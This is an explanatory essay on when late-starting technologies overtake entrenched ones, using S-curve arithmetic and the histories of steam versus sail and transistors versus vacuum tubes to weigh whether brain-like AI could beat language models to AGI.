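# When late-starting technologies overtook entrenched ones, and what the record implies for brain-like AI

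## How an early lead and a higher ceiling trade off

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do the full range of things capable people can do. The leading AI companies are trying to reach it with language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Some researchers expect AGI to come instead from a method that learns on the same principles as the human brain. Nobody has yet made such a method work beyond small demonstrations, so it would start years behind, but these researchers think it would go further than language models, which they expect to level off short of AGI. Both sides cite history. Those who back language models point out that a heavily funded technology seldom loses to something everyone had overlooked. Those who favor brain-like methods point to inventions that arrived long after they became possible, and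 to newcomers that overtook entrenched technologies.

The *incumbent* is the established technology, not the firm that makes it, since one firm may make both rivals. The *late entrant* is the technology that enters serious development, or becomes usable, well after the incumbent does. The incumbent's *head start* is its whole lead in time, performance, investment and supporting industry when the entrant appears.

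A *technology S-curve* plots performance against time or effort. In the usual account, given in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016), each unit of effort improves performance only a little at first, then more as engineers come to understand the technology, then less again as it nears its *ceiling*, the highest performance it can reach. Engineers can be wrong about where the ceiling is.

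An entrant can survive in a *niche*, a use for which it is already the better choice while it is still worse in the main market. *Complements* are the other things a technology needs to work well. Adner and Kapoor distinguish the performance a technology's makers develop from the performance its users get, and complements account for the difference. An electric car's battery and design determine what the car itself can do, but a driver with nowhere to charge it gets much less.

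### The logistic curve

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

P(t) is performance at time t, and K is the ceiling. The midpoint m is the date when performance reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The rate r sets how steeply performance rises, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential term is huge long before the midpoint, which keeps performance close to zero, and it shrinks over time until performance is close to K.

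A technology takes about 4.4/r years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, where r is measured per year. With r = 0.3, the climb takes a little under 15 years. The formula follows from constants given in Levinson's *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, a 2026 note on how different fields date the stages of such curves.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, reports that S-curves were the most common growth curves in the work it covers, and names the logistic as one of the two most used. *Cyclical phenomena in technological change* (2020) models an established technology and its disruptive rival as two logistic curves, each with its own limit and rate.

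### Better in the end, or first to the goal

Arguments about late entrants often confuse two questions: which technology is better in the end, and which first reaches a fixed level of performance, or *goal*. The answer to the first depends only on the technologies' ceilings, while the answer to the second also depends on when each started.

A brain-like method could have the higher ceiling and still not produce the first AGI, because language models might get there earlier and be surpassed only afterwards. But a long lead does not guarantee that the incumbent will win, since the goal may be beyond anything it can ever do.

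*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) plots the performance of an old and a new technology separately from the new one's adoption. Its working hypothesis is that adoption speeds up around the date when the performance curves cross. This hypothesis concerns customer behavior, so the arithmetic of goals would still hold if it were wrong.

### The crossing-level rule

Suppose the incumbent starts ahead, both performance curves rise without pause, and the curves cross exactly once. Call the performance at which they cross the *crossing level*. Then the incumbent is first to reach every goal below that level, and the entrant is first to reach every goal above it that either technology can reach.

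The proof takes a few lines. Take a goal below the crossing level. The incumbent's curve is rising and stands above this goal at the crossing, so it must have passed the goal earlier. At that earlier date the entrant was still behind the incumbent, and therefore still short of the goal. Now take a goal above the crossing level. Neither technology has reached it when the curves meet, so whichever gets there does so later. After the crossing the entrant is always ahead, so on the day it reaches the goal the incumbent is still below. (At the crossing level itself the two tie.)

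The proof holds for any two rising curves that cross once. The logistic formula is needed only to put numbers on the rule.

### A worked example

Suppose both technologies have r = 0.3. The incumbent has a ceiling of 100 and reaches its midpoint in year 10. The entrant has a ceiling of 300 and reaches its midpoint in year 25. The curves cross near year 22.6, at a level of about 98.

A goal of 90 is below the crossing level. The incumbent reaches it in year 17.3 and the entrant in year 22.2, nearly five years later, even though the entrant's ceiling is three times as high. A goal of 120 is above the crossing level. The entrant reaches it in year 23.6, less than a year and a half after reaching 90, and the incumbent never does.

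The entrant stays far behind until shortly before it overtakes the incumbent. In year 15 the incumbent stands at 82 and the entrant at 14. In year 20 they stand at 95 and 55, yet the entrant takes the lead only two and a half years later. Niches matter because someone has to keep paying for the entrant during the two decades when it is worse on the main measure.

If the entrant is delayed by ten years, its midpoint falls in year 35. The crossing moves from year 22.6 to year 32.7, but its level rises only from 97.8 to 99.9. The incumbent still reaches 90 first, now by almost fifteen years, and the entrant is still the only one to reach 120, now in year 33.6. The delay changes which technology arrives first only for goals between 97.8 and 99.9. For example, the entrant would have reached 99 first, in year 22.6, but with the delay the incumbent does, in year 25.3.

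A little algebra explains why the level is so stubborn. Write d for the gap between the midpoints and q for the entrant's ceiling divided by the incumbent's. Let u stand for exp(−r(t − m)) with the incumbent's midpoint as m. The incumbent's performance is then K / (1 + u) and the entrant's is qK / (1 + exp(rd)·u), where K is the incumbent's ceiling. Setting them equal gives an equation with at most one solution, u = (q − 1) / (exp(rd) − q), and putting this back into the incumbent's curve gives

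crossing level = K × (exp(rd) − q) / (exp(rd) − 1)

As the gap grows, exp(rd) soon dwarfs both q and 1, the fraction approaches one, and the crossing level settles just under the incumbent's ceiling. With short gaps the picture is quite different:

| Gap between midpoints | Year of crossing | Crossing level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.0 | 42.6 |
| 10 years | 17.2 | 89.5 |
| 15 years | 22.6 | 97.8 |
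| 25 years | 32.7 | 99.9 |

If the gap is shorter than about 3.7 years, the entrant never has to overtake the incumbent, because its higher ceiling puts it ahead from the beginning. In this model, the length of a head start therefore matters a good deal while it is short. Once it is long, a few years more or less change when a goal is reached but hardly affect which technology reaches it first, which depends almost entirely on whether the goal lies below the incumbent's ceiling.

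This makes the result depend heavily on the ceiling, which is hard to know. Suppose the incumbent's ceiling is really 130, 30% higher than engineers thought, and its midpoint is moved to year 10.9 so that its early record looks almost the same as before. The incumbent then reaches 120 in year 19.2, more than four years ahead of the original entrant, and the crossing level rises to about 127. The error reverses the result for the goal of 120, which no delay to the entrant could have done.

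The entrant's ceiling is also hard to estimate from early results. Far below its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exponential, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint produces nearly the same early numbers as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. Suppose three entrants have ceilings of 90, 300 and 3,000, with midpoints set so that their earliest growth coincides. In year 10 they stand at 3.2, 3.3 and 3.3. The first will never catch the incumbent and the third will reach thirty times the incumbent's level, but no realistic measurement in that year could tell them apart. A related difficulty arises with the spread of technologies through a market. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a paper on road transport and climate policy, states that with two competing technologies, the modeller needs data from beyond the inflexion point to determine the timescale of the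 curve. A claim that an unproven entrant has a very high ceiling therefore needs support other than its early performance. Advocates of brain-like AGI base their claim on the human brain.

### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only if the two technologies can be compared on one measure of performance, their performance curves cross only once, and neither technology affects the other. The historical contests fit all three conditions imperfectly.

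The date when one technology overtakes another depends on how performance is measured, and new technologies often bring a kind of performance that nobody was tracking before. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of computer monitors. Makers of cathode-ray tubes competed mainly on screen resolution, and then liquid-crystal displays offered compactness. A buyer with a small desk would therefore date the overtaking differently from someone comparing resolution. The date also depends on whether performance is measured in development or in use, since a new technology may be ahead on the test bench but behind in the field until its complements arrive. Overtaking is hard to date when the goal is AGI, because doing things "across the board" means passing many thresholds, and brain-like AI and the entrenched approach might pass them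 in different orders.

The pattern of a single crossing does not hold in some markets. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis), a study of 36 technologies in seven markets, found that some rivals crossed in performance more than once and others coexisted without either disrupting the other. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind technically to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years after their entry. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

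The rule can be repaired for cases like this one. Whichever technology is ahead when a goal is first reached has reached it first, so if the lead changes several times, the scale of performance divides into bands, with the rivals alternating as the first to reach the goals in each. The lighting case does more damage to anyone's confidence in having located a ceiling. For most of those years, gas discharge would have looked as if it had reached its own. Sood and colleagues think such pauses are normal. They modelled 25 technologies in six markets as series of sudden steps separated by waits of varying length, and report that this predicted performance better than traditional smooth curves did. That result calls for some caution because the model was their own, but a long wait still looks like a true ceiling until it ends.

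Independence is probably the weakest of the three assumptions. Adner and Kapoor object to drawing the old technology's curve as flat once a rival appears, and list older technologies that kept improving, including sailing ships, carburettors and pond-ice harvesting. These cases do not show that the rival caused the improvement. There is also evidence that rivals can slow improvement. Sood and colleagues found that as the number of competing technologies grew, performance improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. One explanation they consider is that rivals divide limited money, researchers and laboratories.

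An earlier technology's head start can itself affect how a later one improves. Sood and colleagues describe two opposing theories. In the first, the earlier technology attracts most of the resources because investors and researchers avoid risk. In the second, developers of the earlier technology commit to a path before anyone knows much about the market, and developers of a later one can choose a better path. The study's estimates lean towards the second theory, as later entrants tended to improve in smaller steps but with shorter waits between them.

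Some of these influences affect the crossing level more than others. If the incumbent's success deprives the entrant of funding for some years, or if the entrant catches up faster by borrowing the incumbent's tools, the entrant's midpoint moves. When the head start is long, that shift alone barely changes which goals each technology reaches first. The result changes much more if competition pushes the incumbent past its supposed ceiling, or if funders abandon the entrant, in which case its curve stops rising and there may be no crossing.

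## Steam against sail, 1780s to 1910

Sailing ships had carried the world's sea trade for thousands of years when inventors first put steam engines into boats in the 1780s. Steam took more than eighty years to overtake sail in Britain's foreign trade, and another forty to take over nearly all the remaining routes. Shipowners cared about the cost of delivering a ton of cargo, which depended on the length of the voyage. Steamers were already better than sailing ships as ferries when they were still unsuited to hauling grain from Australia. The crossing-level rule needs a single measure of performance, so it applies to each route separately.

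### Engines, hulls and boilers

John Fitch built the first steamboat in 1786, according to *The Wind of Change* (Pascali, 2014), a study of how steamships altered world trade. The boat later ran a regular commercial service on the Delaware River. Early steamboats were small wooden vessels with low-pressure engines and paddle wheels. *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) describes how owners tried them on rivers and lakes, then as ferries and tugs, and later on mail and liner routes. Ferries and tugs were never far from a coal supply, so an inefficient engine was only a small disadvantage.

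Regular steam service across the Atlantic began more than thirty years after Robert Fulton's steamboat first ran on the Hudson in 1807. Woods (2024) notes in *The Collier Problem* that the early ships also carried sails, depended on government subsidy, and took mail and passengers, leaving bulky goods such as cotton to sailing ships. Before the 1850s, most steamers without sails had a range well under 1,000 miles.

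From the 1840s shipbuilders began to replace paddles with screw propellers and wooden hulls with iron ones. The propeller was an advance only for steamships, but builders were soon using iron for sailing ships as well. Williams and Hutchings's *Shipowners and Iron Sailing Ships* starts its history of iron sailing ships in 1838.

The decisive improvement was an engine that expanded the same steam more than once. A simple engine expands steam in one cylinder, then releases it with much of its pressure unused. A compound engine passes the steam to a second, larger cylinder, where it expands again. Elder and Randolph patented their compound engine in 1853, but shipowners gained little from it until higher-pressure boilers arrived in the 1860s, because low-pressure steam has little pressure left after the first cylinder. According to the magazine Sea History (1992), a simple engine working at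 about 20 pounds per square inch typically burned more than 4 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a compound engine at 60 pounds per square inch, with condensers that kept the steam separate from the cooling water, burned 2 pounds or less. Triple-expansion engines, which spread in the 1880s, added a third stage and saved more coal.

### The break-even distance

A steamer has to carry its own coal, which takes up space that could hold paying cargo. The longer the voyage, the more coal the ship needs and the less cargo it can carry. Beyond some distance, called the *break-even distance*, a sailing ship is cheaper because it burns no fuel. This distance grows as engines improve.

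A steamship built in 1855 used about 40% of its cargo space to carry the coal for an Atlantic crossing, according to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, by The Geography of Transport Systems. The crossing is roughly 3,000 nautical miles, so at that rate the coal for a non-stop voyage of 7,500 nautical miles would have filled the entire cargo space. Between 1855 and 1870, the average British steamship's coal consumption per horsepower-hour fell by more than half, according to Pascali, who cites the historian Gerald Graham. The table shows how exactly halving consumption would affect a ship of the same size, power and speed.

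| Non-stop voyage (nautical miles) | Space for coal, 1855 engine | Space for coal, half the consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 20% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 33% |
| 7,500 | 100% | 50% |
| 10,000 | impossible | 67% |

On the Atlantic, the better engine leaves 80% of the space for cargo instead of 60%, so the ship carries a third more cargo while burning half as much coal. Coal use per ton of cargo falls by more than 60%.

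A simple formula combines the two savings. Take a steamer and a sailing ship with equal total space. Let a be the fraction of the steamer that its coal fills per mile of voyage, p the price of a shipload of coal, s the steamer's other costs per mile, and w the sailing ship's cost per mile. Over a voyage of D miles, the steamer has a fraction 1 − aD of its space left for cargo. Each unit of cargo then costs (s + pa) / (1 − aD) per mile by steam and w by sail, and the two are equal at

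break-even distance = (1/a) × (1 − (s + pa)/w)

Suppose the steamer's cost per mile is two thirds of the sailing ship's, and coal accounts for half of the steamer's cost. With the 1855 engine, 1/a is 7,500 miles and the break-even distance is 2,500. Halving coal consumption doubles 1/a to 15,000 miles and cuts the steamer's cost to half the sailing ship's, which triples the break-even distance to 7,500. The two-thirds ratio is chosen to match the break-even distance of 2,500 nautical miles that Woods gives for 1850. His figure for 1890 is 8,600.

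The formula assumes the steamer never refuels. Stopping halfway for coal frees as much space as doubling the engine's efficiency, although it saves no fuel and the coal there may be expensive. Refuelling is probably one reason real costs rose much less steeply with distance than the formula implies. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen 2004) reports estimates by the economic historian Knick Harley for the early 1870s. Carrying a million ton-miles of cargo by steam cost £100 on voyages of 1,000 miles, £111 on voyages of 5,000 and £114 on voyages of 10,000. The cost of carrying one ton the whole way was therefore about 2, 11 and 23 shillings.

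Because steam's costs varied so little with distance, a small improvement could greatly extend its range. If sail had cost £111 per million ton-miles at every distance, steam would have been competitive up to 5,000 miles. Had steam's costs been 3% lower, it would have been competitive past 10,000. Sail's costs did vary with distance, but the example shows why steam's eventual range was hard to predict. A shipowner who knew steam's costs to within 5% could still have been wrong about its range by thousands of miles.

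The range barely grew at first. Kaukiainen says that in 1865 the longest route on which steam could compete for bulk cargo was the Mediterranean fruit trade, at roughly 3,000 miles. Together with the figures from Woods, this suggests that the range grew by about 500 miles in the fifteen years after 1850 and by 5,600 in the next twenty-five. The numbers don't form a consistent series, so the pace is only approximate, but growth sped up at about the right time for high-pressure boilers to explain it. Kaukiainen adds that the gain from switching to steam differed between countries, depending above all on wages and the cost of capital, so there was no single break-even distance for the whole world, even in a given year.

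### What speed was worth

In the worked example, the steamer costs less per mile than the sailing ship, even though it has to buy fuel, because it is faster. A faster ship completes more voyages in a year, which spreads the crew's wages and the cost of the vessel over more cargo.

*From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) measures how much time steam saved, using records of nearly 70,000 arrivals at Barcelona between 1795 and 1915. The records include each ship's origin, type, tonnage, master, cargo and journey time. A raw comparison of average speeds implies that steam cut journey times by 71%, but steamers may have come from easier ports or had better masters. The paper therefore also compares steam with sail on 58,092 non-stop voyages, controlling for route, month, year and the master's surname, and still finds a reduction of about 70%.

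Owners may still have sent steamers to the places where speed was worth most. To address this, the researchers relied on the fact that early steamers were economical only on short routes and moved to longer ones as engines improved. They treated the combination of a route's distance and the year as a source of variation in steam use unrelated to market conditions. With this method, they estimated that steam cut journey times by 61%. The method works only if distance and date affected journey times through steam use alone. Sailing ships were improving too, and if they gained more on long routes than on short ones, the estimate includes some of that gain in steam's effect. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite a later estimate by Pascali, based on 1,667 vessels along the Canadian coast, of only 36%.

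Even so, a time saving anywhere near 61% would have been essential to steam's success. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, drawing on Harley's work, put labor and capital at half of a steamship's costs. Without the 61% saving, each voyage would have taken a steamer about 2.6 times as long, and its total costs would have risen by nearly 80%.

The researchers also found that speeds varied more among steam voyages than among sail voyages, and they conclude that steam's main advantage was speed rather than reliability. But faster ships can vary more in speed without their arrival dates being harder to predict, which weakens this evidence against steam's reliability. Damásio and Mendonça hold that merchants wanted cheap and reliable carriage more than fast carriage. Both views can be right about speed, since steam was cheap largely because it was fast.

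### The turning point

In 1869 the tonnage of British steamships clearing English ports for international trade exceeded that of British sailing ships for the first time, according to Pascali. Sailing ships' share of the tonnage built fell from more than two thirds in the 1860s to 15% in the early 1870s. Ships last for decades, so orders for new ones changed well before the fleet did.

The 1869 date is based on port statistics, which count a ship every time it leaves port. A steamer that crossed the Channel fifty times in a year counted fifty times, while a sailing ship of the same size on its way to Australia counted once. The statistics therefore give more weight to short routes, where steam was strongest. Measured in ton-miles, steam probably overtook sail some years later. This may help reconcile Pascali's date with *The Ascendancy of the Sailing Ship, 1850-1885* (Graham, 1956), which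 placed the great days of sail as late as 1880 to 1885. World trade was expanding quickly, so sailing ships could prosper on long routes even as their share of port traffic fell.

Pascali also uses trade data to date the change independently of the port counts. He calculated the fastest journey times by sail and by steam between some 16,000 pairs of countries, using data on winds, currents and the speeds a clipper could reach in them. He then tested which times better explained trade between countries, using more than 23,000 observations of exports. In the late 1850s, a 1% longer sailing time was associated with about 0.8% less trade, and steaming time had no detectable effect. By the 1870s, the same relationship held for steaming time, and sailing time no longer mattered. The estimate for the 1850s is imprecise, but the results put the changeover in the 1860s, which agrees with the port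 figures.

The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, too late to be the reason steam overtook sail that year. It widened steam's lead afterwards, because sailing ships could not sail through it. Across Pascali's country pairs, the average journey took about 42 days by sail, 20 by steam without the canal and 16 with it.

Harley (1988), in *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913*, found that British freight rates fell only modestly before 1850, then rapidly as metal steamships came into use. He attributes the general decline to metal hulls as well as steam engines, so only part of it can be credited to steam.

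### The sailing ships that carried the coal

Coaling stations allowed steamers to carry less fuel, but for much of the nineteenth century steamers could not stock the stations at a profit. On a long run, a steamer burned so much coal going out and back that it had little left to deliver. Sailing ships burned none of the coal they carried, had small crews, and did not need to keep to a schedule because the cargo was not urgent. Steam companies therefore relied on sailing ships to deliver their coal. Woods quotes an estimate that P&O, a British steamship line, needed 170 of them to supply 50 steamships.

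Woods tried to measure this traffic using Lloyd's casualty returns, which listed the ships lost or damaged each quarter and their cargoes. He counted 2,436 sailing vessels lost between 1900 and 1904, of which 1,813 had a recorded cargo or ballast. Coal was the cargo of 24.6%. By tonnage, it was the largest single cargo in 1900, at over 30%. Many of these ships were bound for ports listed in American naval directories of coaling stations. The sailing ships wrecked in 1890 while taking coal to Valparaíso could have carried 28% of that port's annual coal imports.

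Lost ships may not be typical of all ships. Woods thinks the sample is unlikely to be seriously unrepresentative, but coal can catch fire on its own during a long voyage, which would make colliers overrepresented among lost ships. The proportion is therefore uncertain. It is much more certain that sailing ships were still doing much of this work in 1900, because most of the coal-carrying steamers in that year's returns were on runs of under 1,000 miles.

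Steamers thus depended on sailing colliers for decades after steam had overtaken sail in British ports. Sailing ships gained a trade that steam had created, and steamers got cheaper fuel at distant stations whenever sailing ships became cheaper to run. Steam did not completely replace the sailing colliers until after the First World War.

### What steam won first and what sail kept longest

Steam first won the trades in which customers would pay for speed. According to an undated article in the online archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, sailing ships had permanently lost mail, passengers and perishable goods but still had plenty of other work. How soon steam displaced sail could depend as much on the cargo as on the distance. Steamers were carrying mail and passengers on the Atlantic by about 1840, but Woods estimates that they took another forty years to seriously challenge sail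 for bulk goods such as cotton.

Steam took over the remaining routes in order of distance, shortest first. According to The Geography of Transport Systems, steam services became cost-effective across the Atlantic in the 1860s, to South Asia in the 1870s with the help of the Suez Canal, and to Singapore and Hong Kong by the 1890s. Pascali says that by the end of the 1880s sailing ships remained only in the Australian trade, in trade with the west coast of the Americas and on voyages around the world. Sea History (1999) singles out the grain trade from California to England, and later the trade from Australia to England, as routes where sailing ships held on after steam had taken over elsewhere.

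Steam was slow to replace sail on routes to the west coast of South America because coal was hard to get on the way. Coal at the intermediate stations was so expensive that most steamship companies sailing from the eastern United States loaded enough for the whole run to Coronel in Chile, 8,141 nautical miles around Cape Horn. Woods puts the requirement at 1,400 tons. That much coal would have filled almost half the enclosed volume of an average-sized American steamer in 1890, so only a much larger ship could make the trip profitably. The Panama Canal, which opened in 1914, cut the distance from New York to Coronel by 41%.

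Pascali considers the shift complete by 1910, when merchants no longer used sailing ships on a large scale in international trade. Woods dates the final change in the economics of most routes to between 1910 and 1915. Sail lasted longer in some coastal trades, and Maine's big schooners were still carrying coal cheaply in the late 1920s.

### Did steam make sailing ships better?

Sailing ships kept improving while they were losing trade. In a thesis on historic hulls, Cannon found that the average windjammer, the large sailing ship of the late nineteenth century, had more capacity than the earlier clippers and sailed better against the wind. Many writers have supposed that competition from steam caused such improvements, and this supposed response is known as the *sailing-ship effect*. *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines it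 as improvement that people intentionally seek in an old technology as a new rival emerges. Establishing the effect therefore requires evidence that sailing ships improved because of steam, not only that they improved.

Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, doubted that firms respond in this way at all. He re-examined two supposedly exemplary cases in detail and found the effect in neither, then briefly reviewed two more with a similar result. He concluded that the effect, if it occurs, is probably rare. Case histories are a good way to find out what firms were trying to do, but four of them are weak evidence of how rare the effect is.

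In *The “sailing ship effect”*, Mendonça (2013) used quantitative evidence and a systematic review of maritime history, and found that sailing ships modernized before the steamship became an effective competitor. Speed records also suggest that improvement began early. In *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution*, Kelly and Ó Gráda used logbook entries from 1750 to 1850 to compare the speeds of British, Dutch and Spanish ships in similar winds, and found substantial gains. Steam cannot have prompted the earliest gains, because steamships did not yet compete on any ocean.

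De Liso, Arima and Filatrella reached the opposite conclusion in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* (2023). Their new statistical analysis of the contest confirmed the effect, and they describe a struggle of about sixty years that brought unexpectedly large advances in sail. Part of the disagreement may be over when steam began to threaten sail. The clippers and most iron sailing ships came after the Atlantic steam packets of the late 1830s, but many of the same improvements came before steam became viable in long-distance bulk trade in the 1860s. The route-by-route history makes the later date more plausible for builders of long-distance ships, though some of them may have seen the danger early.

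Two other papers tested for a statistical link between sail and steam, using the average tonnage of British ships as a stand-in for technical progress. Damásio and Mendonça's *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (2018) covered 1814 to 1865, and their 2022 paper covered 1865 to 1914. Each first tested whether one year's growth in the size of one type of ship helped predict the next year's growth in the other, after allowing for British GDP. It did not, in either direction or either period. Each paper then sorted yearly growth into five classes, from very slow to very fast, and used a more flexible model to estimate how a year in one class changed the odds for the next. In this model, sail's growth predicted steam's in the early period but steam's did not predict sail's, which is the reverse of what the sailing-ship effect requires. For the later period, the model showed one technology leading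 and the other following.

These results deserve little weight. Each rests on about fifty annual observations spread over five classes, and the flexible model was used after the simpler one had produced no findings. Average tonnage is also a poor measure of improvement in a technology that is losing its market. As steamers took over the short routes, small sailing ships would have left the fleet, and the average size of those remaining would have risen even if nobody had built better ships.

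Improvements in sail, whatever their cause, could have mattered only on the longer routes. In the worked example with the more efficient engine, cutting the sailing ship's costs by 10% reduces the distance over which steam can compete from 7,500 miles to about 6,700. Sailing ships would then have kept a 7,000-mile trade, at least until engines improved again, but the cut would have made no difference on the Atlantic.

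## Transistors against vacuum tubes, 1947 to the 1970s

Radios, televisions and computers all need a component that lets a weak electrical signal control a stronger one. For the first half of the twentieth century, that component was the vacuum tube. Lee de Forest built the first amplifying tube in 1906. About forty years later, in December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. Transistors passed tubes in American unit sales about seventeen years after that. As with steam and sail, which technology was better depended on the use. Transistors became the better choice for hearing aids more than a decade before they did for color televisions.

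### How each device works

Inside a vacuum tube, a filament heats a surface called the cathode until electrons escape from it. A positive voltage on another electrode, the anode, pulls them across the vacuum. A wire grid sits between the two. A small change in the grid's voltage causes a large change in the current, so the tube amplifies. A negative enough voltage on the grid stops the current completely, so the tube can also act as a switch.

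A junction transistor does the same work inside a solid crystal of germanium or silicon. It has three layers: the emitter, the base and the collector. A small current into the base, the thin middle layer, allows a much larger current to flow between the other two. Without the base current, almost nothing flows. The crystal already contains the charges that carry the current, so it doesn't need to be heated.

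Most of the tube's disadvantages come from the filament. It uses power whenever the equipment is on, even when the tube is idle. The filament of a 6SN7, a common type in early computers, uses nearly 4 watts. The heat limits how closely engineers can pack tubes together, and the glass has to be large enough to enclose a vacuum around the hot parts. Tubes also wear out, much as light bulbs do.

### The arithmetic of tube failures

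Many engineers once doubted that a machine with thousands of tubes could work. Doug McIlroy remarks on The Unix Heritage Society mailing list (2018) that anyone who extrapolated from the failures in a five-tube radio to a 5,000-tube computer would have thought computing a gamble. The University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work* credits the university's own ENIAC, completed in 1945, with settling the question. Another contributor to the list points out that Tommy Flowers had already built the British Colossus machines, with 1,600 to 2,400 tubes each, starting in 1943.

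ENIAC's chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, made ordinary tubes much more reliable. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*, he chose tubes that had already run past the period of early failures and ran them at about a quarter of their normal voltage. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change* reports that the machine still lost one of its nearly 18,000 tubes every day or two. The maintenance team learned to find and replace a failed tube in 15 minutes.

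If each tube fails on average once in L hours, independently of the others, a machine with N tubes has a failure about once every L/N hours, and its chance of running t hours without a failure is exp(−tN/L). With 17,500 tubes and the better figure of one failure every two days, L is 840,000 hours, or 96 years. No tube would have lasted that long, because L describes how seldom tubes fail in the reliable middle of their lives.

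| Number of tubes | Average time between failures | Chance of 8 hours without a failure | Time in working order, with 15-minute repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,500 | 48 hours | 85% | 99.5% |
| 175,000 | 4.8 hours | 19% | 95% |
| 1,750,000 | 29 minutes | 1 in 17 million | 66% |

The last column is too favorable to the largest machine, since finding one dead tube among 1.75 million would surely take more than 15 minutes. A machine with a billion tubes, fewer than the transistors in a modern processor, would lose a tube every three seconds.

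More reliable tubes could raise this ceiling. McIlroy mentions later machines with 50,000 tubes, which at ENIAC's failure rate would have broken down every 17 hours. Tubes three times as reliable would have brought that back to two days. But for a machine ten times as large to break down no more often, its tubes had to be ten times as reliable, and the power needed to heat their filaments also rose tenfold. At 4 watts each, the filaments of 175,000 tubes would use 700 kilowatts.

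Transistors could ultimately be improved further than vacuum tubes, but tubes reached some important goals first. ENIAC, which used tubes, was running two years before anyone had made a transistor.

### Why Bell Labs wanted a replacement

Bell Labs began looking for a substitute while tubes were still getting better. Attempts to make practical semiconductor devices had begun in the 1930s, according to a review in *Book Reviews* of John Tilton's study of the industry. AT&T connected telephone calls with huge numbers of electromechanical relays, which were slow and had contacts that wore out. Tubes were a poor alternative because thousands of filaments would have had to stay lit even when no one was calling. A better radio tube would not have solved this problem, since it would still have had a filament.

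*The Transistor in Industry* (Dukat, 1956) lists relay and switching work among the uses where tubes had been unable to compete with mechanical devices. Dukat, who managed transistor engineering at Raytheon, a maker of both tubes and transistors, thought transistors made a fully electronic telephone switchboard feasible. AT&T therefore had a reason to pay for the transistor even if it did not beat tubes at what they already did well.

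The filament's problems were a reason to replace vacuum tubes, but not a reason to choose the transistor over other replacements. The American government also funded work on new kinds of gas-filled tube and on magnetic amplifiers, which had no filament either and controlled a current with a coil around a magnetic core. History of Computer Communications recounts that the computer maker Sperry Rand announced in 1956 that magnetic devices would make both tubes and transistors obsolete. Someone who correctly judged in 1950 that tubes were close to their limit in large machines could still have bet on the wrong successor.

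### Closing the gap, 1947 to 1959

Bardeen and Brattain's device was a point-contact transistor, with two fine metal contacts pressed against a piece of germanium. It was small and used little power, but it was noisy and hard to manufacture consistently. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, opened the first mass-production line in 1951 and made 6,000 transistors that year, according to the Computer History Museum. In July 1952, mail-order catalogs listed them at $18 each. Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production* (1952) concluded that they were practical only where extreme miniaturization or another special need ruled out tubes.

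Bell Labs announced the junction transistor in 1951, and noise soon became less of a problem. Dukat describes a record-player amplifier in which the transistor's signal-to-noise ratio was 6 decibels better than a tube's, or about four times better in power. He adds that this circuit put the tube at a disadvantage and that transistors were not always quieter.

Transistors had more difficulty at high frequencies. In a tube, the anode's voltage pulls electrons across the vacuum, but in the transistors of the early 1950s, charges crossed the base by diffusion, which is slow. Diffusion time rises with the square of the distance, so halving the thickness of the base cuts the time to a quarter. Dukat's rule of thumb was that a transistor could match a tube's power gain only up to about a fifth of its *cut-off frequency*, the frequency at which its current amplification falls to 70% of the low-frequency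 value. An ordinary broadcast radio needed a cut-off of about 8 megahertz, which commercial transistors could reach. By the same rule, a television amplifier working at 200 megahertz needed a cut-off of 1,000 megahertz, though Dukat thought somewhat less would do because tubes also performed badly at that frequency.

A thinner base also reduced the voltage a transistor could withstand. As the voltage rises, a region without free charges spreads through the base, and if it reaches the emitter, the transistor short-circuits. Dukat says this happened at around 10 volts in typical transistors with a cut-off frequency of 30 to 40 megahertz, but the circuit driving a 21-inch television picture tube needed a swing of more than 100 volts.

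This conflict came from one way of making transistors, not from transistors in general, and engineers escaped it by changing how they made the base. In the diffused-base transistors then in development, impurities from a hot vapor soaked into the crystal and formed a very thin layer. Varying their concentration through the layer created an electric field that pushed charges across, raising the cut-off frequency about fivefold for a given thickness. The region without free charges no longer spread into the base, so the transistor could take higher voltages. Dukat reports cut-offs of 500 megahertz. Ed Thelen, on a website about the IBM 1401 computer, recalls reading an engineering journal article that claimed to prove transistors would never amplify above audio frequencies. He does not identify the article, so his memory is weak evidence of what experts generally believed.

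The next step was to replace germanium with silicon. Dukat put the practical upper limit for most germanium circuits at 150°F, compared with 275°F for silicon, a difference that mattered a great deal in military equipment. Bell Labs had made a silicon transistor by January 1954. That May, Texas Instruments, unaware of that work, announced that it had silicon transistors for sale, according to the Computer History Museum's *1954*. Silicon transistors were expensive, and Dukat expected them to remain so. He thought consumer products would seldom use them, because germanium was better in every respect except heat, and manufacturers could not cheaply recover the silicon they wasted. By the end of the decade silicon was the industry's preferred material, and it has remained so since.

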